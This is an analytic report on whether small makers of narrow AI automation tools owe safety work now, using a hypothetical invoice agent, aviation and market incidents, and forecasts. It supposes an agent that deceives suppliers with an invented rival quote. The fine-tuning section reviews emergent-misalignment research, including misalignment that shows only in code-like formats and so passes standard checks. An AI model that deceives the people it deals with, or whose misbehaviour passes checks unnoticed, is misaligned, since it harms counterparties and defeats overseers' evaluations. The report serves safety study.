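# Do makers of narrow automation tools have safety obligations for where the AI industry is heading?

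## The question, and the argument that makers of narrow tools owe safety work now

A narrow automation tool is a product that carries out one kind of task, such as paying invoices or braking a car, with little human work. Many firms, called toolmakers in this report, develop and sell such tools, usually built on another company's AI model. The wider AI industry is building systems that act with less and less human direction. Should toolmakers already be looking for and reducing the harm their products could do during development, without waiting for a law to require it? Does the answer depend on where the rest of the industry is going, or only on what their own products do?

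### An invoice tool in three versions

A hypothetical firm of 20 people sells software that reads invoices. It spends $500,000 a year on access to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data so that other firms can adapt it to many tasks. Version 1 of the product finds the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, puts them in a table, and leaves the rest to a clerk. Version 2 also pays the bills that the clerk has approved. Version 3 writes to suppliers and negotiates discounts or later payment dates without being asked.

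All three versions could use the same underlying model, but each has more autonomy than the last, meaning it decides and does more without a person directing or approving it. There is no agreed way to measure autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" can take over the work at any point. The system contacts an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. An "observer" can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. A customer running version 2 is something like an approver, though they must approve every bill. A customer running version 3 is close to an observer, unless the firm builds in checks.

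*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale based on the number of tasks instead. On that scale, a system that does a single automated task has "restricted" autonomy, however independently it works, so version 3 would rank near the bottom because it only handles invoices. That ranking seems wrong for present purposes, since a supplier who receives version 3's emails has good reason to care whether a person is watching and little reason to care whether the software can do other kinds of work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre avoids this problem in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by treating autonomy, generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) as separate properties, so that a system can have plenty of one and little of the others.

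Version 3 is also an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, so its definition is a fair guide to current usage. Version 1 doesn't meet the definition, and Version 2 is debatable because it acts on a bank account but makes no plans.

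Agents raise the problem of alignment, which is whether a system pursues what its makers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Suppose the firm instructs version 3 to lower its customers' costs, and version 3 does so by telling a small supplier about a cheaper rival quote that doesn't exist. The firm never intended that, though the customer might be happy with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By this definition, a product can be misaligned with the people it writes to even when it is aligned with the customer who pays for it.

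Bengio and colleagues call an AI system narrow if its designers meant it for one specific task or a few very similar ones. The invoice software is narrow by that definition, but the model inside it is not. Much of the literature on AI safety deals only with general-purpose systems. Casper and colleagues, for instance, leave out narrow ones such as self-driving cars. A narrow product built on a general model fits neither category well.

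### What the firm might answer for

The firm might be responsible for its own product's behaviour, as when version 2 pays a forged invoice that the clerk approved without proper checking. It might also be responsible for what others build or do with the product. For example, a customer could connect version 2 to its own purchasing system and remove the approval step to save time. And the firm might be partly responsible for the direction of the industry, because its fees help pay for the next model and its customers get used to software that acts alone.

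Good engineering fulfills a toolmaker's duty about its product, but not any duty it has about where the industry is heading. People tend to confuse the two. A flawless invoice agent pushes the industry toward autonomy at least as much as a faulty one does, and probably more, because it sells better.

Researchers have already tried to divide responsibility for the harm that a particular AI system does. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) splits it among the developers of AI systems, the institutions that deploy them and the people who use them, and adds that sharing responsibility does not dilute it or make the shares equal. Casper and colleagues divide the management of risks from agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them alone can ensure that agents are reliable. Responsibility for where a whole industry goes is harder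 to divide, because nobody has a list of the parties involved and each can argue that a larger one is more responsible.

"Responsible" also has several meanings, and the argument below depends only on what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help prevent or repair something, as distinct from blame for having caused it. Suppose version 2 sends $40,000 to a fraudster. A court may have to decide who must compensate the customer, which is a matter of legal liability and depends on contracts and jurisdiction. The firm's staff may ask whether somebody was careless, which is a matter of blame and depends on what that person knew at the time. Forward-looking responsibility concerns whose job it was, before the payment went out, to make such payments unlikely. A firm with a spotless record can have this responsibility, so a toolmaker who replies "we didn't cause any of this"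 may be right about blame and still owe some work.

### Where the industry is heading

Few people dispute where the AI industry is heading. Casper and colleagues report that companies deployed far more AI agents in 2025 than before and that the agents became more autonomous over the same period, though *Defining AI Agents* notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is about how fast the change will come and how it will affect people.

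Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), members of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they derive a speed-up of 1.7 times attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a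 speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

This forecast warrants some caution because it moved so far on one report. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, the estimate covers a single company, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But several of their cruder extrapolations, which use different data, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

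On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a contrary view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they deny that capability sets the pace of social change. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years, and patients won't notice much until somebody reforms the trials. They also see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. Two of the three made a similar argument a year and a half earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they consider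 society's resilience to failures the most neglected of these.

A third worry is that people could gradually lose most of their influence without any sudden leap in AI or any AI rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. As AI takes over work and decisions, that need weakens. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that delegate more to AI, and the winners can use their wealth to shape policy in favour of further delegation. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with older machines, which automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people free to move to more complex work. Reading invoices seems similar to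 those narrow tasks. Version 3 is more concerning because it negotiates with suppliers, which is close to choosing them, and the choice of suppliers is among the decisions Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that they show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't simply notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on the economy spills over into politics and culture, where resistance would have to come from.

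Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves the least time to wait for a law, but it also gives a toolmaker the smallest role. If they are right, the decisive events will take place inside a few large laboratories within about a year, and it's hard to see how a 20-person invoice firm contributes to those events or could prevent them. Kapoor and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, put much more weight on what ordinary organisations do with AI, so the firm's choices look like a small part of the process itself.

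### The argument in five premises

The case for safety work now can be put as follows.

1. A tool sold for a narrow task can carry risks beyond that task.
2. Its maker contributes to, or takes part in, the industry's move toward autonomy.
3. Whoever does so ought to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.
4. Such steps are open to a small maker, and they work.
5. Waiting for regulation would leave the risk standing too long.

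If all five claims hold, the toolmaker ought to start safety work now. But some of them can hold without the others. Someone who thinks version 3 could do real damage has grounds for demanding work on version 3, whatever they think about the future of AI. Only the claim about contribution extends the duty to the industry's direction, and a reader could reject that claim and still accept much of the rest.

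The argument that narrow tools carry wider risks begins with how firms build them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes firms that modify another company's foundation model by training it further or adding software around it. These firms can increase risk by making the model more capable or weakening its safety features, and they can do so accidentally while making a legitimate improvement, such as giving the model access to a bank account and an email address. The objection is that most narrow tools do one routine task while a person checks the result, so their errors are minor, like a bookkeeping error from a misread invoice.

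The firm contributes to the industry's direction by paying a model company $500,000 a year and showing its customers that software can be left to act on its own. The counterargument is that this sum is negligible in an industry whose investment this year, according to Casper and colleagues, is on track to exceed the output of a top-30 national economy, so the industry would head in the same direction without the firm.

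The moral premise comes from ordinary life, where people who take part in a risky activity owe some care even if others run most of the risk. The argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which has to mean something different for a company of 20 people than for one with thousands. A critic will say that a firm selling a lawful product to willing customers owes them only a product that works, and that the future of AI is the responsibility of governments and the companies that build the models.

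A small firm could have a person review and approve each action before the software carries it out, or test version 3 on invented suppliers before letting it write to real ones. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, though they are writing mainly about general-purpose systems and add that developers also need stronger incentives to adopt good practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a firm without enough access to the underlying model, or enough information about it, may be unable to find the risks it has created, let alone fix them.

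The remaining question is whether makers of narrow tools should wait for regulation. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint they felt unable to exercise alone. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, responded the same week, "We can't pause." If even the largest companies are waiting for somebody else to act, rules for invoice software may be a long way off. But a firm that guesses ahead of the law may spend scarce money on the wrong precautions while its competitors spend nothing.

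## Whether a narrow tool is low-risk

The objection to the first premise is that a narrow tool can make only minor mistakes. That is roughly right for version 1 of the invoice software, which fills in a table for a clerk.

"Reads invoices" describes the software's task but leaves out most of what determines how bad a failure could be. It omits the software's permissions (such as whether it can pay from a bank account or only view it), how many customers run the same copy, which model it uses, and what other systems act on the results. The number of customers matters even when nothing else changes. Suppose the software misreads one bill in 1,000, as a careful clerk might. With 400 customers who each process 500 bills a month, it makes 200 mistakes a month. Clerks make their mistakes at different times, but if a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the software may make the same mistake for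 all 400 customers on the same morning.

### Autonomy grows by small steps

A firm can end up with a highly autonomous product without deciding to build one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* helps show how, using a five-level scale that treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the underlying model's capability. A very capable model can therefore be at level 1 if it has to ask before each action.

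| Level | User's role | What the user does | Invoice software at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the software helps on request and carries out only what the user approves | Version 1, and version 2 as sold |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part of it | A version that drafts a payment plan which the clerk edits and partly carries out |
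| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the software leads | A version that runs the month's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers to favour |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the software is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Version 2 with automatic payment of routine bills, or version 3 with sign-off on large deals |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch everything off | Version 3 |

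Version 2 fits level 1 better than level 4 because it waits for the clerk on every bill, although it resembles level 4 in having the clerk approve payments.

The product wouldn't stay at level 1 for long. A customer with 2,000 bills a month will soon ask the firm to let bills under $500 from known suppliers go through automatically. A programmer could add that setting in an afternoon, and it would move the product to level 4 without any change to the model or the product's description on the website. Next year somebody raises the limit to $5,000. Each change is a reasonable answer to a complaint, but nobody considers how much the product has changed overall since version 1.

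A narrow tool may come to operate with less human oversight even if its software doesn't change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "rubber stamping", where users approve actions without really checking them, as an unsolved problem at level 4. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk of the same thing where an AI only analyses information and a person makes the final decision. A clerk who has approved 3,000 correct payments in a row is probably not reading the next one very closely. Customers can also give a tool more autonomy when they set it up. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that people design agents on business platforms at levels 1 to 2, but that the agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

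An agent's autonomy level does not determine its risk by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for ranking agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. This is a sensible default, but it can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the tools available to the system. A program that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do almost nothing, so it could do far less damage than a level 2 agent with access to the payroll. Neighbouring levels can also be about equally risky, as when a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent can do so after one click.

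### A narrow function with a lot of authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 Max airliner, had a very narrow function. The Max had larger engines, mounted higher than on the previous model, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and MCAS pushed it back down. According to Fortune (2020), the purpose was to make the Max feel to pilots exactly like earlier 737s.

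MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that Boeing's original safety analysis had MCAS moving the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The version that flew had the same job but could move it by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, about four times as far. The stabiliser's full travel in that direction was just under 5 degrees, so two activations without correction could use up nearly all of it.

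On 28 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air 737 Max gave a reading that was off by 21 degrees. After the pilot retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. Boeing hadn't told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the captain and first officer didn't understand what was happening. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), a third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit, and his help seems to have been crucial. The same fault returned the next day on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed after MCAS again responded to bad data from one sensor, killing 157 people. Authorities then grounded the 737 Max worldwide.

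Boeing did rely on a human safeguard, the pilots. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that they would respond within three seconds, and it classed the hazard as "Major", two steps below the most serious category. Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that this assumption was wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly. There had been a warning in 2012, when, Fortune reports, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and thought the result could be catastrophic.

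The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including poor record-keeping by the airline, so the crashes don't prove that a narrow function alone can bring down an aircraft, or that such functions can't be fixed. KSL's *US House report* notes that the FAA kept MCAS and, among other changes, required it to take data from two sensors. An invoice agent won't cause anything like the crashes' 346 deaths. But if version 2 can empty a customer's bank account, and the only check is a clerk who is supposed to notice a changed account number, the firm is relying on an assumption about human attention much like Boeing's. It could test that assumption by slipping some forged invoices into a test queue.

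### Harmless parts interact

In the cases so far, one product has too much authority or too little supervision. Sometimes the harm comes from combining products that each do what their makers intended.

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* by the staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Traders were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program's only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

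Keeping a seller to 9% of the market should stop it from overwhelming the market as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon there weren't. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes, and it recovered only after an automatic safeguard at the exchange had stopped trading for five seconds.

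By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, as other firms' automated systems paused or withdrew. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. The fund company finished its sale in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

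People still disagree about how much of the crash this seller caused. The exchange that runs E-Mini trading objected at the time that the seller's orders were a small part of the total, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been placing large fake orders that day. The dispute affects who deserves the blame, but either way, a modest selling rule had an effect on 6 May that nobody could have discovered by testing it alone.

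Something similar could happen with version 3. Suppose it persuades suppliers to wait 30 days longer for their money. If one customer does this, it is ordinary good management. But a small supplier whose 40 largest customers all use the software could run out of cash, even though each of the 40 negotiations would look fine in the logs. Reed and colleagues say more generally that some risks arise when technologies from different companies interact, so they may not appear until the customer uses the system, and that no company in the chain can see all of it.

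Permissions can combine in the same way. Salesloft's Drift is a sales-chat tool that answers visitors on business websites. Many customers had connected it to their databases at Salesforce, a large customer-management software company, so that it could pass on the details of likely buyers. These connections use access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that attackers with stolen Drift tokens had exported large amounts of data from numerous companies from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. Google said more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

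The thieves wanted the databases that Drift could open, so the quality of its chat software made no difference, and no AI misbehaved. A firm whose invoice software connects to 400 customers' accounting systems is in the same position. Even if the company is small and its product modest, a thief who broke in could reach all 400 sets of accounts.

### Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere

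The fourth mechanism concerns the model itself. Toolmakers often adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. One would expect this to change little besides how the model does that task.

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to harm people, none of which was in the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the widely quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original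 team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues trained one control group of models on secure answers to the same requests, and another on the same insecure answers but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and they suggested that the cause was the malicious intention implied by giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

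The effect also appears outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which matters because a firm could plausibly have subtle errors in its data without noticing. But misalignment appeared only when a large share of the examples were wrong, a quarter for health and three quarters for code.

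How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight openly available models on 13 datasets for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the largest comparison of its kind this autumn. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero. The figures are uncertain because each combination had only one training run. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score, and the training method may not have reached enough of Qwen3.8-27B to change it.

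Schreiber and Goldstein's results are more reassuring. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models generally did worse. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. I think the two results conflict less than they seem to.

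On insecure code, the eight models in the later study averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, so smaller models seem to resist that dataset. But they don't resist every dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell in all four large models trained on insecure code.

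Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters, and could raise or lower misalignment by strengthening or weakening them. On this account, the model learned many characters from its original training text, and training on bad examples makes it act like one of the unpleasant ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model changes character. They could largely predict misbehaviour from how close a question was to the training data in the model's internal representations. Closer questions led to more misbehaviour, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

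Stopping training early or retraining the model afterwards can limit the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the coding task before they become misaligned. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal with 120 examples of secure code, but this result may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an equally fast recovery in a smaller model, but it largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length.

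A more serious worry is that a repaired model may only look repaired. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25%. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of only 0.41% in the code-like format. This kind of misalignment is a particular problem for a narrow tool, because its everyday inputs are the ones most like its training data. The tool could do well on general safety questions and still misbehave in ordinary use.

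None of this applies to the invoice firm if it doesn't fine-tune. If it fine-tunes on correct readings of invoices, the controls suggest that the risk is low. Vetter and colleagues also found that ordinary human-written documents, even ones about villains, did not reliably cause the effect, whereas artificial questions and answers made from the same material did. Version 3 is the more plausible danger. Suppose the firm trains it on the negotiations that saved customers the most money, and some of those succeeded because the negotiator invented a rival quote. The firm would then be training a model on narrow, successful dishonesty, and nobody has measured what effect that particular dataset would have.

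### When a narrow tool is low-risk

The ordinary view of narrow tools is still reasonable for many of them. They have bounded inputs, take only reversible actions, and leave the decision to a person. Version 1, for example, outputs only a name, an amount and a date, which leaves no room for harmful opinions even if its model had acquired them. The worst likely outcome is a wrong figure in a table, which the clerk corrects or the supplier complains about. Software that sorts receipts or suggests spellings is much the same, and an elaborate alignment programme for it would waste money.

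A tool can sometimes do without one of these conditions if the others are strong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that even level 5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, or where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse. Automatic braking in a car is an example of the second case, since a driver who had to approve it would act too late. Staufer and colleagues describe a milder form of containment in HubSpot's Breeze agents, which work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools and so have limited effects on anyone else.

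But these conditions depend on how customers use the product as well as what the firm sells, and they can stop being met. Someone could ask four questions to judge whether a tool is low-risk.

1. Could someone undo the worst action its permissions allow, even if it happened to every customer on the same day?
2. Does a person with enough time and information to refuse see each action before it affects anyone else?
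3. If a thief stole its access keys, or other software reacted to what it did, would the harm still be minor?
4. If the firm has trained the model further, does it know that the examples are free of errors and tricks it wouldn't want repeated?

Four yeses make a good case that the tool is low-risk, at least until it gets a new permission, connection or model. A no means that the tool's narrowness isn't enough to show it is low-risk, though it doesn't prove the tool is dangerous. Version 1 passes easily if it has access only to the invoices. Version 3 fails the second question by design and probably the first, because the firm can't undo the harm if a supplier goes out of business. Whether version 2 passes depends on the customer. A clerk who knows the suppliers and checks 30 bills a week is a real safeguard, but one who approves 500 bills with a single click is not. Even with a careful clerk,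 the firm still has to protect its keys to the bank accounts.

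## Whether one firm's tool changes where the industry goes

The second premise, that a toolmaker contributes to the industry's move toward autonomy, is partly a causal claim. It implies that if the invoice firm closed tomorrow, or never released version 3, highly autonomous systems would arrive later or turn out differently. It's easy to describe how this could happen but hard to show that the effect is above zero. Some people think narrow tools push the industry away from autonomy.

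### How a small firm could speed things up

The best-documented way a toolmaker influences the industry is by paying the company that supplies its model. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research page that draws on the AI company's stock-market filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue. If the invoice firm bought its model from Anthropic, its $500,000 would put it in this group, though well below the average of about $2.2 million. The figures don't separate toolmakers from banks or hospitals that use the model directly.

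A few toolmakers may be big enough to matter individually. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's filing, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of the company's revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both programming tools. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, but according to Sacra the five largest still accounted for about a quarter.

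Toolmakers can also cut what they pay the leading laboratories. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) describes Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. Model costs drove its gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But a firm that switches gives another developer a prominent user.

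A toolmaker may also supply the model company with training data. The invoice firm handles 2.4 million bills a year for its 400 customers, and every correction by a clerk records a mistake and the right answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships between about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. It describes it as common for user data to flow back and improve the models that other firms build on. The map shows which organisations deal with each other, but not how much data they exchange or how much that data improves a model. If the invoice firm's contract bars the model company from training on customers' data, the clerks' corrections won't improve the model in this way.

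Some companies make training material their main product. *You Better Mechanize*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes the launch statement of Mechanize, a startup that develops "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" for the full automation of the economy. The invoice firm has much of what it would need to build such an environment, including real documents, correct outcomes and rules for spotting a wrong payment. If it sold a simulated accounts department to a model company, the buyer would use it to train its next model. The firm might then contribute more per dollar than it does through its fees, though any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

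Customers' habits are harder to trace. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people rubber-stamp a tool's output more as they use and trust it more, but gives no data. A company that has let software pay its bills for two years might hesitate less before letting an agent do its purchasing, or it might have become stricter after one bad payment. Sales figures suggest that delegation is growing. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that more customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps. But those customers may be delegating more because the models have improved, and the figures don't show that using narrow tools led them to do it.

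The firm also puts pressure on its rivals. If version 3 wins customers, other makers of invoice software will have to respond, and they may be tempted to cut safety work under the same pressure. A 20-person firm could have an influence out of proportion to its fees, since a feature that four competitors copy also reaches all of their customers. The evidence that toolmakers react to competition concerns a much larger competitor. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. The claim that one small toolmaker makes others automate further rests on general reasoning about markets, without a figure to support it.

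### Whether narrow tools slow the move instead

A company with good invoice software has one less reason to buy an agent that can do any office job. If customers met enough of their needs with narrow tools, demand for general agents would be weaker, and money and talent might move away from them.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the most detailed version of this alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that AI research consists of tasks, such as designing and testing systems, which developers can automate one at a time. He expected this to produce "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, rather than the single general agent pursuing its own goals that many people had pictured. Some of the services would develop new ones as needed. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent can, though none would need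 long-term aims of its own. Invoice software would be one of these services, and nobody would have to build a general agent.

Drexler didn't claim that nobody would build general agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". The essay also argues that once developers know how to build well-behaved general systems, with or without tools as components, they can probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. Drexler's model therefore shows that general agents may be unnecessary, but not that people will refrain from building them.

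Aguirre wants them to refrain, and he relies on regulation rather than better tools to bring that about. He would have governments cap the computation that developers use to train and run AI. Developers whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this rule. Such a law would give narrow tools a commercial advantage they don't have today. Without it, Aguirre expects the race toward general systems to continue, since they have been the field's goal from the beginning.

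A more optimistic essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, predicts that the market will choose narrow systems without intervention. It claims that 1,000 specialised networks would outperform one general system given the same data and computing power. That may well be true of reading invoices, where a small model can be fast and cheap. But the resources are rarely equal, because the developer of a general model can spread its cost over millions of users. The essay also claims that a network can't carry out a multi-stage plan if its parameters are fixed after release. But today's agents have fixed parameters and complete long tasks by keeping a record of what they have done.

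Gwern argues that tools tend to turn into agents, partly for economic reasons. Suppose the invoice software needs 5 seconds to read a bill and the clerk needs 60 seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast model would cut the total from 65 seconds to 60, while removing the clerk would cut it to 5. As the software gets faster, the clerk accounts for more of the remaining delay. People can also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, Gwern reports that from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

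Gwern also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, or how long to spend on a problem, will often learn and answer better than one that can't. And an agent can always behave like a tool by giving answers and doing nothing else, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when to stop acting, as Gwern acknowledges, and that is a large assumption for someone worried about safety.

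Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Ordinary costs can slow it too. Say the clerk's minute costs 50 cents, the software gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a wrong payment is lost for good. Checking a $100 bill then prevents an expected loss of only 10 cents, and checking is worth the cost only for bills above $500. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors, that threshold rises to $5,000. A customer who only wants to save money will therefore have a person check large payments, but will raise the threshold each time the model improves.

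Recent evidence from the software market mostly supports Gwern's view. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that companies are moving some of their traditional software spending to Anthropic and OpenAI. In data from the procurement firm Zip, AI providers as a group accounted for 8% of spending. If narrow software were replacing demand for general models, one would expect money to move the other way. But the category is loose, since it includes firms such as Cursor that sell their own products built on other companies' models.

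Narrow tools can also become parts of a general system. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* that when OpenAI released a version of its GPT-6 model for legal work in September, the announcement included 26 new ChatGPT plugins from legal software vendors. This looks a little like Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model controls it. Similarly, *llms as a planning overhang* argues that language models that only answer questions will speed things up once agents arrive.

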